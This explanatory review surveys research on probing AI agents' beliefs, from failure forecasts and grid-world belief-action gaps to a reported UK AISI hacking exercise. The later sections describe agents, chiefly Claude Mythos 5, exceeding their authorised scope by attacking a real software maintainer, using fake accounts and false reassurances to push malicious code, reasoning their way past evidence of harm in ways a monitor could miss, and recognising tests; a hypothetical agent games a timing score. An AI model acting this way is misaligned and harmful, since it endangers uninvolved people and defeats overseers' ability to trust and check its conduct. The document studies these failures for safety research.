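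Li and colleagues attribute the weak early signal to changes of direction. One question asked for a headmaster who had taught a future Nobel laureate and later became an ambassador. The agent searched for headmasters who became ambassadors, then for headmasters who had taught a Nobel laureate, and its confidence fell from 70% to 55%. When it combined the clues and found the right man, its confidence rose to 95%. Its early confidence was about searches it later abandoned. On one of the three sets of questions, 87% of runs contained at least one such change, and the average across all runs was 8.5. Confidence was almost unrelated to the outcome before the last change and moderately related five steps after it. For these tasks, the researchers found that letting the agent finish, then restarting if its final confidence was low, worked better than interrupting it partway.

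The contrast with coding may come from what the agents could check. A research agent can compare its answer with every clue in the question and review its own search history. The second agent in the coding study saw only a patch and the surrounding code, and the tests that decided the outcome could cover cases it had missed. The studies also used different models, so this explanation is untested.

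An agent's forecasts can have a high AUROC even if the agent can't tell how its current attempt is going. Hathidara (2026), in *Can an Agent Learn to Predict Its Own Failure?*, points out that forecasts can rank runs correctly by reflecting how easy the task is, how well the attempt is going, or how close the run is to ending. To isolate how well the attempt is going, he compares successful and failed attempts at the same task, at the same step.

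Hathidara trained a small, older model, Qwen2.5-7B, to make better forecasts. At each step it states a confidence *c* between 0 and 1, and after the run it gets a reward that depends on the outcome *Y*, which is 1 for success and 0 for failure:

Reward = 1 − (c − Y)²

With this reward, an agent does best on average by reporting its chance of success honestly. If the true chance is 30%, an agent that reports 0.3 gets an average reward of 0.3 × 0.51 + 0.7 × 0.91 = 0.79, while one that reports 0.9 gets 0.3 × 0.99 + 0.7 × 0.19 = 0.43.

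Training on recorded runs of ALFWorld's household games raised the AUROC from 0.52 to 0.68. But a formula that used only the step number and output length, and not the agent's confidence, reached 0.79 on the same runs. When Hathidara trained the agent on live runs, its calibration error, the average gap between stated confidence and actual success over groups of similar forecasts, fell from 42 points to less than 12. From its first step, the trained agent could recognise many of the tasks it would fail. It was much less able to tell a good attempt from a bad one at the same task, which is what a person needs to know when deciding whether to interrupt a run.

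### Whether the task can be done at all

A low forecast can mean that a task is too hard for the agent or that nobody could do it. Chen, Hayashi and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic Self-Awareness*, ask about the second possibility on its own. They took tasks that an agent could complete, from command-line work and from the retail part of τ²-bench, and made blocked versions of them:

| Kind of block | Example | When the agent can know |
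|---|---|---|
| Infeasible | Recover eleven records when only five ever existed | From the request or the initial state |
| Ambiguous | Modify an item but keep its order in a state that allows cancellation | From the request |
| Trap | Change an order that turns out to belong to another customer | Only after looking up the order |

In a separate probe that doesn't affect the run, the researchers ask the agent for the probability that the task can be completed as requested. Unlike a forecast of success, this estimate can be checked against a definite answer, because the researchers know which tasks they blocked. That answer doesn't depend on the agent's skill, so an agent that correctly judges a task to be possible is still right if it then fails at the task.

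With GPT-5.5 as the agent, the probe separated possible from blocked command-line tasks well, with an AUROC of 0.89, but on retail tasks the AUROC was only 0.63. Chen and colleagues then used a program to search for better versions of the software around the model, including its prompts and stopping rules, without changing the model. One search rewarded only the correct handling of blocked tasks, and the other also rewarded completing the possible ones. On new retail tasks, the AUROC rose to 0.86 after the first search and 0.83 after the second. The difference between the two searches could easily be chance.

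Of the 32 tasks that were possible, the first version completed 28.1% and the second 59.4%, the same as the original software. Neither version refused any of these tasks, so refusals don't explain the difference. The exact figures are uncertain because each version attempted each task once, but the versions differed greatly in success despite giving nearly equal answers about what was possible.

The researchers also asked the agent to reconsider, without hinting at which answer was right. On retail tasks, it corrected 57.9% of its wrong judgments about feasibility and changed 2.5% of its right ones to wrong. The agent may have gathered new evidence after the first judgment, so this doesn't show that it knew the answer all along. The search had also used these same tasks to choose the software.

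The probe is separate from the run, so the agent's answers may differ from what it assumed while working. Chen and colleagues therefore checked whether the agent also identified the obstacle during the task. It did so in 54 of 64 blocked command-line tasks. There were only 26 tasks in which it also stopped in the required way and gave the correct reason, without inventing a result.

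## Agents whose answers are right and whose actions are wrong

In October 2026, Okcu and colleagues described three decisions in which an agent in a grid world moved towards a blocked cell, although the model behind it correctly reported that the cell was blocked. The agent used gpt-oss-20b, a small open model from OpenAI. On a nine-by-nine grid, the agent has to pick up a key, go through a locked door and reach a goal. Before each move, it receives a text drawing of the whole grid and is told whether it holds the key. It reasons in writing, then moves up, down, left or right. If it moves into a wall, it stays where it was.

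The researchers questioned the model separately, in a forked probe. They showed it the same drawing and part of the reasoning from the original decision, but not the move it had made. The three cases come from 13 decisions they had picked for close study, nine of which were mistakes, so they show that an agent can move against a correct answer, but not how often it does. The model may also have worked out the answer only because the researchers asked.

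### The two parts of a mistake

Okcu and colleagues go beyond single cases by measuring *regret*, the value an agent loses by not taking the best action. An agent that is unsure of its surroundings can lose value because it chooses badly given what it believes, or because it doesn't know something that would have changed its choice.

Suppose an agent believes with probability 0.7 that a door is open. Going straight to the door is worth 1 if it is open and 0 if it is locked, while fetching the key first is worth 0.6 either way. The agent fetches the key, even though going straight to the door has a higher expected value of 0.7.

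| | Door open (0.7) | Door locked (0.3) | Expected value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Go to the door | 1 | 0 | 0.70 |
| Fetch the key | 0.6 | 0.6 | 0.60 |
| Best action in each case | 1 | 0.6 | 0.88 |

Let b(s) be the probability that the agent gives to state *s*, and V(s, a) the value of action *a* in that state. The expected regret of the chosen action is:

Δ = Σ b(s) × max V(s, a′) − Σ b(s) × V(s, a) = 0.88 − 0.60 = 0.28

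The first term takes the best action in each state separately, which the agent could do only if it knew the state. Without that knowledge, it can at most pick the single action with the highest expected value, which is going to the door, at 0.70. Subtracting this number and adding it back splits the regret into two parts:

R = max [Σ b(s) × V(s, a′)] − Σ b(s) × V(s, a) = 0.70 − 0.60 = 0.10

I = Σ b(s) × max V(s, a′) − max [Σ b(s) × V(s, a′)] = 0.88 − 0.70 = 0.18

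Δ = R + I

R is the *belief-action gap*, the value the agent loses by not taking the best action under its own belief. I is the *value of perfect information*. If the agent had gone to the door, R would have been zero, but I would still have been 0.18, because the door might have been locked. Being able to check the door first would be worth up to 0.18 to the agent.

### Before and after reasoning

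Applying these formulas to a real agent requires estimates of what it believes and what it values. Okcu and colleagues took the beliefs from *internal readouts*, using classifiers trained to infer from the model's network activity where the agent was, whether it had the key and whether the door was open. They left the model's answers out of the calculation because they came from separate questions.

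For the values, they looked for a score *g* for each state that made the agent's actual moves as likely as possible, assuming that the agent prefers moves that lead to higher-scoring states:

Probability of move *a* = exp[g(state after a)] ÷ Σ exp[g(state after a′)]

They made both estimates twice for each of 3,194 decisions, once when the model had to move without reasoning and once after it had reasoned. The last two columns cover the 762 decisions in states that the classifiers hadn't seen in training.

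| | All, before | All, after | New states, before | New states, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Expected regret | 0.681 | 0.582 | 0.700 | 0.670 |
| Belief-action gap | 0.467 | 0.268 | 0.316 | 0.199 |
| Value of perfect information | 0.214 | 0.314 | 0.384 | 0.472 |

Reasoning reduced the belief-action gap by 43% overall and by 37% in the new states. The decoded beliefs also became vaguer, so the value of perfect information rose. Okcu and colleagues conclude that reasoning can align actions with beliefs without making the beliefs more precise.

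The rise in the value of information is odd because the drawing shows every cell, so anyone who reads it correctly has nothing left to find out. The vagueness must come from the model misreading the drawing or the classifiers misreading the model, and some evidence points to the classifiers. Before the model reasons, they read its activity at the end of the prompt, just after the drawing. Afterwards, they read it at the end of the reasoning, often more than a thousand words later, and their accuracy on the agent's exact position in new states fell from 34.8% to 13.1%. But the model can still refer back to the drawing, so it doesn't need to store its position at the end of the reasoning. In a check on 15 states, the model answered every question about neighbouring walls correctly, while the classifiers' accuracy was as low as 73% for one direction.

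The values are even less certain. In states left out of the fitting, they predicted 29.2% of the moves made without reasoning and 45.2% of the moves made after reasoning. Random guessing among the four moves would get 25%. The researchers fitted the values to the agent's own choices, so the gap would necessarily be zero if the values explained every choice and the decoded state was certain. Part of the measured gap may therefore come from a poor fit, and the gap may shrink after reasoning partly because the fit improves.

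### A different diagnosis of the same model

An earlier study of gpt-oss-20b, by several of the same researchers, traces many of the agent's mistakes to what it believed. In *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents*, Arghal, Chen and colleagues (2026) had the model navigate to a goal on grids of 7 × 7 to 15 × 15 cells. They trained a classifier to decode a map of the whole grid from the model's internal activity, then worked out the best move on that map. On average, 82.5% of the agent's moves were optimal on the decoded map. Of the moves that were wrong on the real grid, 57.9% were right on the decoded one, as if the agent had misread the grid and then acted sensibly.

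Some of this agreement is due to chance. In an open grid, two of the four directions usually lead towards the goal, so even a random map would make many wrong moves look right. In mazes, where fewer moves can be right by luck, the decoded map accounted for only 37.4% of the mistakes. The agent's moves matched the real grid more often (87%) than they matched the decoded map, which suggests that the map was an imprecise copy of what the agent used. Arghal and colleagues got a better match when they allowed for several likely positions of the agent and the goal.

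The researchers also found mistakes that seem to come from the agent's values rather than its beliefs. One version of the grid had a key but no door, so the key was useless. The agent still picked up the key in 17% of runs, and 75% of its wrong moves were towards it. The researchers suggest that the model associates keys with progress because of games in its training data.

An attraction like this would change the result of the door example. If fetching the key were worth 0.75 to the agent instead of 0.6, it would be the best action under the agent's belief, and the belief-action gap would be zero. The gap would also be zero if the agent actually gave the door a 0.5 probability of being open instead of 0.7. An investigator who misestimates either the value of fetching the key or the agent's belief can mistake a consistent choice for a failure to act on a belief.

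### A reference player that sees only what the agent sees

*Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) uses a related term, the *knowing-doing gap*, for when a model writes out the correct procedure for a problem and then doesn't follow it. *STOCKTAKE* (July 2026) measures such a gap in a stock-ordering task, using fixed prices instead of values inferred from the agent's choices. Each unit costs about $4 to ship by sea and $15 by air, and each unit that customers want but can't get costs $20.

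The six hidden factors are demand, suppliers, freight rates, the port, product quality and a canal. The agent sees only their effects. To judge its orders, the researchers need to know how well it could have done. A reference player that could see the hidden changes would order extra stock as soon as demand rose. Comparing the agent with that player would penalise it both for acting badly and for not knowing something it had no way to know.

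The reference player in STOCKTAKE therefore gets the same weekly reports as the agent. It updates a probability for each state of each hidden factor by Bayes' rule, simulates about 200 possible futures, and picks from a short list the action that costs least on average. At the other end of the scale is a simple rule that orders up to a fixed level every week and ignores all the symptoms:

Skill = (cost of the simple rule − cost of the agent) ÷ (cost of the simple rule − cost of the reference player)

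In one episode, the rule cost $9,101, the reference player $6,932 and Claude Sonnet 5 $8,539. Compared with the rule, Claude saved $562 and the reference player saved $2,169, so Claude's skill was 562 ÷ 2,169 = 0.26.

The agent must write a rationale with each order, and a language model marks which hidden factors the rationale names as current problems. *Detection lag* is the number of weeks from the start of a problem until a rationale first names it. The *knowing-doing rate* is the share of correctly diagnosed problem weeks in which the agent still runs out of stock, so a high rate is bad. Each model played 50 episodes once:

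| Model | Skill | Problems noticed | Detection lag, in weeks | Knowing-doing rate | Stockouts in problem weeks it did not diagnose |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 0.62 | 88% | 0.40 | 26% | 14% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 0.49 | 88% | 0.42 | 34% | 19% |
| Grok 4.5 | −0.13 | 87% | 0.32 | 24% | 12% |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | −0.23 | 84% | 0.32 | 26% | 11% |

All four models noticed most of the problems, usually in the week they began. But Grok 4.5 and DeepSeek-V4-Pro, which named problems fastest, spent more on average than the rule that ignores symptoms. The knowing-doing rate doesn't explain this difference, because it counts only empty shelves, and an agent can also waste money on excessive precautions. For example, DeepSeek recognised a two-week canal closure, then fixed its freight rate for four weeks, flew in stock and ordered 80 units when about 20 were selling each week and 117 were already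 on their way. Another limitation, shown in the last column, is that every model ran out of stock more often in weeks when it had diagnosed the problem than in weeks when it had missed it, probably because severe problems are easier to notice and harder to withstand.

Naming a problem is also only a small part of understanding it. In one episode, Claude Sonnet 5 correctly identified congestion at the port. The warehouse was empty, but Claude declined to order because 104 units were due within three weeks. Many of those units were held up by the same congestion. The researchers treat this as a failure to act on a correct diagnosis. But Claude seems to have misjudged when the stock would arrive, which in Endsley's terms is a failure of projection. Asking it how many units would arrive next week might have exposed the error.

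The reference player also has an advantage in projection because it knows the true probability that each problem will continue, such as 85% a week for port congestion, up to a limit. The agent gets only a general description. How much to order depends heavily on how long a problem will last, so some of the shortfall in skill may still come from not knowing these probabilities.

In other cases, the agent may have been right not to act. The researchers note that in 63% of the episodes with quality problems, GPT-5.4 named the problems in its rationales but never paid for an inspection. An inspection saves about 70% of the defective units. At worst, about 6% of units are defective, or 1.2 in a delivery of 20. Even if each defective unit cost $15 in repairs and $20 in lost sales, an inspection would save only about $29, which is less than the $40 it costs.

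False alarms don't count against a model either. An agent that named all six factors every week would miss nothing and have a lag of zero. SACRI, the nuclear control-room test, avoided this by also counting reported changes that hadn't happened. In STOCKTAKE, false alarms would affect only a model's costs, and they could be one reason the models that named problems fastest had the highest costs.

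### Spoken beliefs, decoded beliefs and moves

*Why Do LLMs Struggle in Strategic Play?* (Sobotka, Karabag and Topcu, 2026) compares models' answers, their actions, and the information classifiers decode from their networks. In the simplest game, the model and an opponent each choose A or B, and a table gives the points for each combination. The opponent chooses A with a fixed probability, which the model has to infer from earlier rounds. The other games are a form of poker with hidden cards and a party game in which one player doesn't know the secret word. The main experiments use Llama 3.1 70B, Qwen3 32B and gpt-oss-20b.

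The classifiers were more accurate than the models' stated answers on four of the five hidden facts tested, including the opponent's strategy and card. The exception was the secret word, for which the researchers had to use a cruder readout. In early rounds of the simple game, the decoded beliefs changed about as much as Bayes' rule required, but by round ten the correlation between the actual and required changes had fallen by more than half. A correct readout early in a game is therefore weak evidence about what the model believes later.

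The researchers then calculated what each model would have earned by choosing the best reply to its decoded belief. That reply would have raised the model's expected payoff in about 95% of games. Llama's actual choices closed only 34.4% of the gap between random and perfect play. The models also earned less than they would have by choosing the best reply to the beliefs they stated.

Much of this failure may have little to do with beliefs about the opponent. In the study's example game, B earns the model 9.6 or 7.9 points and A earns 4.2 or 4.4, so B is better whatever the opponent does. The payoffs in this experiment were random, and with random payoffs one choice is better against both of the opponent's moves in half of all games. In those games the best reply is the same whatever the model believes, so a model that chooses the other action has failed to compare the payoffs.

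The models were also biased towards the letter A. When the best reply was A, Llama often gave it a probability above 0.9, but when the best reply was B, the probabilities were lower and widely spread. Listing B first didn't remove the bias, so it came from the letter, not its position.

The opposite mismatch also occurred. In one test, the model had to work out which of two types its opponent was. In the hardest version, where the types differed only in their payoffs, the type was least decodable from the network, yet Llama chose the best reply to the true type in 94% of games. It may not have needed to know the type. In the paper's example, both types' payoff tables reward playing the opposite of the opponent's move, so the model would only have to notice which move the opponent usually made.

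The three models had to answer with a single letter and no written reasoning. Newer models do better. GPT-5.4 mini would have earned a higher payoff in 8.5% of two-action games and 28.1% of three-action games if it had chosen the best response to its own stated beliefs. GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.6 could reason in writing first, and their bias towards particular letters mostly disappeared. Claude often stated its belief about the opponent in that reasoning.

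### Answers read from an agent's network

An internal readout adds nothing to the text the agent reads, so an investigator can take one before every action without interrupting the run. A forked probe doesn't disturb the run either, but the copy has to compose an answer, whereas a readout uses activity already in the network. The drawbacks are that the investigator needs access to that internal activity and that a classifier can answer only the kind of question it was trained on.

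In *Probing Emergent Semantics in Predictive Agents via Question Answering* (2020), Das, Carnevale and colleagues at Google DeepMind and Georgia Tech trained agents to explore a simulated room full of coloured objects. The agents earned a point for each object they visited and never saw any language. A second network, the decoder, started from the agent's internal state at the end of a run and answered English questions such as "What shape is the red object?" in one word. The researchers trained the decoder on correct answers but blocked this training from changing the agent.

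The study compared three agents. One learned only to explore, while the other two also learned to predict what they would see next. Of those two, CPC|A had to tell the true upcoming view from views taken from other runs, and SimCore had to generate the view itself. All three explored well enough to visit every object more than once.

| Agent | Correct answers about shape | Correct answers about colour |
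|---|---|---|
| Decoder with no view of the room | 4% | 10% |
| Exploration only | 4% | 10% |
| Exploration and CPC\|A | 6% | 8% |
| Exploration and SimCore | 72% | 81% |

The first row shows how well the decoder could guess from the questions alone, and it did no better with two of the agents. A more powerful decoder didn't help with the agent that had only learned to explore, so that agent probably hadn't retained the answers. Agents with similar results on the task had therefore retained very different amounts about the room. However, the task didn't require them to remember colours or shapes, so the experiment doesn't show that SimCore's agent used what it had retained.

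Recent work tries to read an agent's goal and its chance of success from the model's internal activity. *Goal-Drift Probes* (2026) applies simple classifiers to activity in the middle of Qwen2.5-7B's network as it plays ALFWorld's household games. The classifiers identify the agent's task with 83.4% accuracy, averaged so that each task counts equally. They also predict failure three steps in advance, with an AUROC of 0.989. On runs collected separately, the AUROC was between 0.88 and 0.91, which is probably closer to what a user could expect. The method also worked on Llama-3-8B.

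High scores like these need a check on what the classifier is detecting. Hathidara found that a formula based only on the step number and output length could predict ALFWorld failures fairly well for the same model. *Goal-Drift Probes* partly rules out the possibility that the classifier relies on such cues. It removed everything in the activity that varied in proportion to the step number, and the AUROC stayed at 0.939 or above. The classifier might still be recognising hard tasks instead of failing attempts, and Hathidara's comparison within a single task would distinguish the two.

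Predicting failure is also different from detecting that an agent has lost its goal. *Learning to Steer LLM Agents and Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) defines goal drift as a temporary subgoal coming to dominate the overall goal, for example when an agent keeps searching a topic after it has found the key information. But an agent can keep its goal and still fail, for example because it can't find a bowl it needs. The classifiers detected nearly the same pattern of activity before different kinds of failure, so they can warn of a failure but are less useful for identifying its cause.

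### Changing what the model reads or represents

Even an accurate readout doesn't show that the agent uses the information. The classifier may have found something that plays no part in the agent's choice, or it may have worked out the answer itself from raw information in the network. Sobotka and colleagues tested the second possibility by training an equally simple predictor on the facts in the prompt instead of the model's activity. This predictor did no better than chance at finding the game's equilibrium, so the model must have computed part of that answer. But it predicted the opponent's strategy almost as well as the readout did, so the classifier may have worked out that strategy itself. Their payoff calculation used the readout of the opponent's strategy.

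Spoken answers have a similar weakness, because a model can compose one on request, including when it is asked afterwards and calls its own conduct harmful. There is some evidence that spoken answers and choices have a common source. Sobotka and colleagues examined a model's activity just before it chose a move. They could decode what the model would say about its opponent from this activity more accurately than they could decode the truth about the opponent.

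A more direct test is to change the belief and see whether the action changes. Sobotka and colleagues did this by taking the pattern that their classifier associated with a belief and adding it to the network's activity. In the simple game, this moved the models' choices in around 70% of trials towards those they would make if the belief were true, compared with 50% by chance. When gpt-oss-20b played poker, it worked only about half the time, no better than chance. Writing the decoded belief into the prompt changed the models' choices much more, but didn't consistently earn them more points.

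Okcu and colleagues found a larger contrast between editing the text and editing the network's activity in their grid world. In some tests, they interrupted the model's reasoning, added a sentence saying that a second look at the grid showed a different move was correct, and made the model choose immediately. In others, they left the text unchanged and edited the network's activity at up to 12 of the last words or word fragments.

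| Intervention | Switched to the intended move |
|---|---|
| Added sentence, when the model's final choice had a probability below 70% | 100% |
| Added sentence, when it had a probability of 95% or more | 62.5% |
| Adding a pattern associated with the intended move | 3.6% |
| Adding a random pattern of the same size | 3.6% |
| Replacing all the activity at those words with activity from another decision | 20.8% |

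A neutral sentence changed the preferred move in only 9.6% of cases, so the content of the added sentence mattered. In another experiment, the researchers gave the model the drawing from one decision and the beginning of the reasoning from another. The model assigned a probability of 60 to 67% to the move that matched the reasoning, and 13 to 17% to the move that matched the drawing.

These results show that the written reasoning strongly influences the move, but not that beliefs about the grid do, because the added sentence told the model which move to make. A sentence stating a false fact, such as that the cell to the right is a wall, would more directly test whether beliefs matter. The failed edits to activity are also hard to interpret. Arghal and colleagues found that replacing activity in a single layer of the network had no effect, but that replacing it in all layers could change the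 move if they chose the right words. A belief may be spread across too much of the network for small edits to change it.

Okcu and colleagues also followed the model's answers as it reasoned, asking after successive sentences whether there was a wall on each of the four sides, whether the agent had the key and whether the door was open. The model's preferred move changed 682 times, but only 14 of those changes coincided with any of the six answers switching between right and wrong. The model switched from a good move to a bad one 161 times, and all six answers stayed correct in 66 of those cases.

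But the six questions may have the kind of gap Li and colleagues' check is designed to find. None of them covered which way round leads to the door, and the model's belief about that may have changed.

The answers did help predict mistakes. When the model preferred a good move, the researchers tried to forecast whether it would abandon that move within the next three sentences. They scored the forecasts on a scale where random guessing gets 0.066 and perfect forecasting gets 1. A forecast based on the model's progress and current preferences scored 0.273, and adding the model's answers about the grid raised the score to 0.334.

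## Agents asked whether their conduct is wanted and whether the task is a test

The drawing of the grid world showed whether a cell was blocked, but nothing in an environment shows whether a person would approve of what an agent is doing. A success score may not show it either. Suppose a user asks an agent to make a program run faster, and a script scores the result by timing the program. An agent that alters the clock the script reads will get an excellent score without speeding anything up. An investigator could ask the agent whether the user wanted this.

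Questions about conduct are probes like any other, but their answer keys come from different places:

| Question | Where the right answer comes from |
|---|---|
| Are you allowed to act on this target? | The written instructions |
| Would this harm a real person? | Facts that the environment may not record |
| Is this what the user wants? | The user's intentions, many of them unwritten |
| Is this a test? | The people who set the task |

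### An attack on a stranger's software project

In July 2026 the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests AI models, ran a hacking exercise. The agent had to find a piece of data called a flag in a simulated network and submit it. Scoring depended only on the flag, so an agent that got it by attacking a stranger would have passed.

UK AISI reported in August that agents acted against real people or organisations in 10 of 122 runs. The institute had deliberately left the internet connected and switched off the safeguards against hacking. It counted 19 such actions, 17 by Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 and two by OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) reports such actions in nine of 43 Mythos 5 runs.

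In the worst case, described in UK AISI's *Investigating alignment failures in AISI's incident* (2026), Mythos 5 submitted malicious code to a software project unrelated to the exercise and created fake accounts to pressure its maintainer into accepting it. The maintainer never accepted the code, and the institute found no harm. According to XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026), another developer warned publicly that the code was malicious, but the agent replied with reassurances and continued until its token allowance ran out.

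Some of the exercise's instructions were also faulty because they prohibited using the network needed for the intended solution. Mythos 5 tried to use that network anyway in seven of the ten runs with these instructions.

In its reasoning, Mythos 5 called the people it was targeting "personas", as if they were characters in the exercise. In August, Axios' *Safety testers find more examples of OpenAI, Anthropic models hacking during testing* (2026) reported that the institute didn't yet know when the agent understood that its actions were real, or how far it believed the scenario was fictional. The institute's researchers couldn't settle this from the record of the run, so they later asked the agent.

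### Replaying the run with more facts

In *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour in UK AISI's July 2026 Security Incident*, Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026) restarted the run from just before the agent submitted the code. They could do this because long tasks commonly use *compaction*. When the record grows too long for the model to read, the model writes a summary and continues from that. Editing the summary changes what the agent appears to have learned so far.

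They first replaced misleading words such as "persona" with neutral ones. They then added up to 16 clarifications, for instance that the agent had found the project through a coincidental keyword match, that the maintainer was outside the authorised targets, and that an attack would affect real people. From each edited summary they did two things separately:

- **Continue the task.** The agent had up to 50 turns. Another model invented the responses to its commands, so nothing reached the internet. The researchers counted a run as a continued attack if the agent completed, attempted or prepared a harmful action against the maintainer.
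- **Ask.** The agent answered direct questions, such as whether attacking would harm a real person and whether the maintainer was in scope.

The questions were asked in forked copies of each run, so they couldn't influence the attack. The number of clarifications took nine values from 0 to 16, and each model continued the task 25 times at each value, for 225 runs per model.

Mythos 5 needed about four clarifications before it called the attack harmful and out of scope more often than not. Its attack rate didn't change as the clarifications accumulated, and with all 16 it attacked in all 25 runs. The researchers then added a section to the summary headed "DO NOT ATTACK", which repeated that the maintainer was real and told the agent to undo what it had done. Mythos 5 still attacked in three of 25 runs.

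That last result is alarming, but it is also a large drop. The summary had already stated that the maintainer was real, out of scope and at risk of harm, so the new section mainly added a prohibition. This stopped Mythos 5 most of the time, although the facts about harm had had no visible effect on what it did. With 25 runs, the true rate of attack despite the prohibition could plausibly be from 4% to 30%.

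The results also suggest that questioning the agent would probably not have caught the July attack. Without clarifications, Mythos 5 usually did not call the attack harmful and out of scope, and the original summary was more misleading than the version the researchers started from.

### Comparing answers with attack rates

The answers and the attacks come from different copies of the run, so no single copy both called the attack harmful and carried it out. The rates can still show an inconsistency. Suppose one judgment governed both, so that the agent attacked only when it would also have called the attack harmless. Then, for any given summary:

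Attack rate + share of answers calling the attack harmful ≤ 100%

If an agent attacks in 70% of runs and calls the attack harmful in 90% of answers, the two rates add up to more than 100%, so a single judgment can't explain both. Mythos 5 attacked in every run with all 16 clarifications, so every answer that called the attack harmful conflicts with what it did.

Six of the seven models in the main comparison often attacked in situations where they said attacking would harm real people. They were Mythos 5, Mythos 5.1, Opus 4.8 and Opus 5 from Anthropic, and GPT-5.5 and GPT-5.6 Sol from OpenAI. The seventh, Anthropic's Opus 5.5, didn't attack.

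However, the finding for half of the models that attacked depends on the question. When the researchers asked whether the maintainer was real, without mentioning harm, Mythos 5, Opus 4.8 and Opus 5 still showed a clear conflict, but the other three showed a slight one at most. The word "harm" may have prompted a more cautious answer. A model could also doubt that the maintainer was real and still accept that somebody might get hurt.

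### Reasons that all pointed the same way

When Mythos 5 answered that the maintainer was simulated, it gave reasons. Järviniemi and colleagues listed 15 kinds of reason that they considered clearly invalid and counted how often each model used them. A common one was that the maintainer must be an AI agent planted by the designers because the project contained an instruction file for an AI coding assistant, but many human programmers keep such files.

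Another argument was circular. The agent reasoned that responsible designers would never require an attack on a stranger, so this stranger had to be part of the exercise. That follows only if the attack was the intended solution, which is what the agent needed to establish. The agent also treated a good reason not to attack as permission to do it.

Every model gave some invalid reasons, but Mythos 5 gave the most, even compared with less capable Anthropic models. All the invalid reasons supported the conclusion that the maintainer was simulated. Honest mistakes should at least occasionally support the opposite conclusion, so the researchers suspect *motivated reasoning*, in which the agent's reading of the evidence is biased toward the conclusion that lets it continue.

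Further support came from the 25 runs with all 16 clarifications, in which Mythos 5 was asked about the maintainer after each turn of its attack. As the attack went on, Mythos 5 more often answered that the maintainer was simulated and that attacking would help it solve the exercise. It also gave more invalid reasons.

New evidence could have justified this change. To check, the researchers had Opus 5 read the commands and their results, but not the agent's reasoning, and judge whether they connected the maintainer to the exercise. It judged that the evidence was against a connection in 18 runs, neutral in six, and for a connection in one. Mythos 5's answers had therefore mostly moved against the evidence. Opus 5 had itself attacked in these replays, although here it had no task to complete.

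This trend complicates the claim that Mythos 5 attacked people it considered real. Mythos 5 called the attack harmful when asked at the start of the continuation, but the harmful action could come many turns later, when its answer might have changed. Researchers could resolve this by comparing each harmful action with the turn-by-turn answer given just before it.

Motivated reasoning also makes an agent harder to supervise. Anthropic had concluded that its monitor, a program that reviews records of runs, would probably have missed one of the company's earlier incidents because the agent's reasoning made its actions look legitimate.

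### Why a right answer can accompany wrong conduct

An agent that calls an attack harmful and attacks anyway may be doing one of several things, and each calls for a different test:

| Explanation | A comparison that would test it |
|---|---|
| The question prompted a judgment that the agent hadn't made | Leave the question and answer in the run, and see whether it attacks less often than an unquestioned copy |
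| The agent gave the answer that a questioner would expect | Ask in several ways, some of which don't hint at the right answer |
| The agent had made the judgment and acted anyway | Look for the judgment in its reasoning or its network activity before the action |

The agents' written reasoning gives some support to the idea that the question prompted the judgment. Depending on the model, only 11 to 57% of the attacking runs in the replays contained explicit reasoning about harm to real people or systems. In the rest, the agent may not have considered such harm until it was asked. But this can't be the whole explanation for Mythos 5, which still attacked when all the clarifications were in place and the summary it was working from spelled out the harm. Leaving the question in the run would change its behaviour only if reactivity, the effect of being questioned, were stronger than the effect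 of those written facts.

Models answered differently when the question didn't mention harm, which fits the idea that they give the expected answer. Järviniemi and colleagues suggest a related cause in training. Models may have learned to judge conduct well when asked directly, without this carrying over to long and difficult tasks. If so, their answers are sincere, as far as the word applies, but have little influence on what they do while working. Testing this would require details of how Anthropic trained the model, which the researchers didn't have.

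Agents sometimes considered the harm and went ahead. In one replay, Opus 5 wrote that it should weigh the risk of harming real people and noted evidence that the project was unconnected to the exercise. It investigated further and eventually stated that the maintainer was simulated. Other agents dropped a plan against one person after similar reasoning, but later attacked the maintainer. Some treated a routine message to keep going as authorisation.

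Even here, the agent usually talked itself out of the judgment before acting, rather than acting against a judgment it still held. Written reasoning may also leave out what determined the choice. The researchers used only reasoning, answers and actions. A readout of the network just before the action, like those used to estimate the belief-action gap, could show whether the model still represented the maintainer as real.

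For Mythos 5, the evidence fits motivated reasoning better than a settled belief that it was harming someone. It recognised the harm when asked at the start, but as it worked, its answers shifted towards whatever allowed the attack to continue. There is less evidence for the other models, because only Mythos 5 was questioned turn by turn.

### The same zero for different reasons

To find out whether the July attack was a fluke, Järviniemi and colleagues built 100 simulated hacking exercises. Each began with a summary of failed attempts, which put the agent under pressure to try something else. The researchers recorded how often each model tried to deliver malicious code to someone outside the exercise and, when it stopped short of that, the main reason stated in its reasoning.

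| Model | Attempted delivery | Main reason for stopping short |
|---|---|---|
| Mythos 5 | 60% | Practical obstacles |
| GPT-6 Astra | 32% | Out of scope or harmful |
| Opus 4.8 | 8% | Practical obstacles |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 7% | Out of scope or harmful |
| Opus 5 | 1% | Out of scope or harmful |
| Mythos 5.1 | 0.3% | Out of scope or harmful |
| Opus 5.5 | 0% | Out of scope or harmful |
| GPT-5.5 | 0% | Practical obstacles |

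GPT-5.5 and Opus 5.5 have the same score, but GPT-5.5 mostly stopped because it didn't expect the attack to work, so it might well attack where doing so is easier. The figure for Opus 4.8 may be too low, because in 153 of its 200 runs it reached its context limit before it had used all its turns.

### Is this a test?

Another possible reason Opus 5.5 behaved well is that it recognised the exercise as a test of its conduct. Investigators check for this by searching the agent's reasoning for unprompted suspicions of a test and by asking it afterwards what the exercise was for.

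Asking a model about the purpose of a task can give a very different result from counting how often it suspects a test unprompted. Mythos 5 raised the possibility of an *alignment test*, one that checks whether a model acts as intended, in 2% of its runs. When the researchers asked an open-ended question about the purpose of the evaluation, 45% of its answers identified an alignment test, including answers that also named a test of skill. The question reveals part of the answer by mentioning an evaluation, and it invites the model to look back over the whole run for clues. The 45% shows how often Mythos 5 could work out the purpose when prompted, while the 2% is closer to how often it considered the possibility while deciding what to do. It may also have suspected a test without writing that down.

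Neither figure measures how well a model can tell tests from real work. All 100 exercises were alignment tests, so a model that called everything an alignment test would score 100%. A proper measure would mix recorded tests with recorded real tasks and count false alarms.

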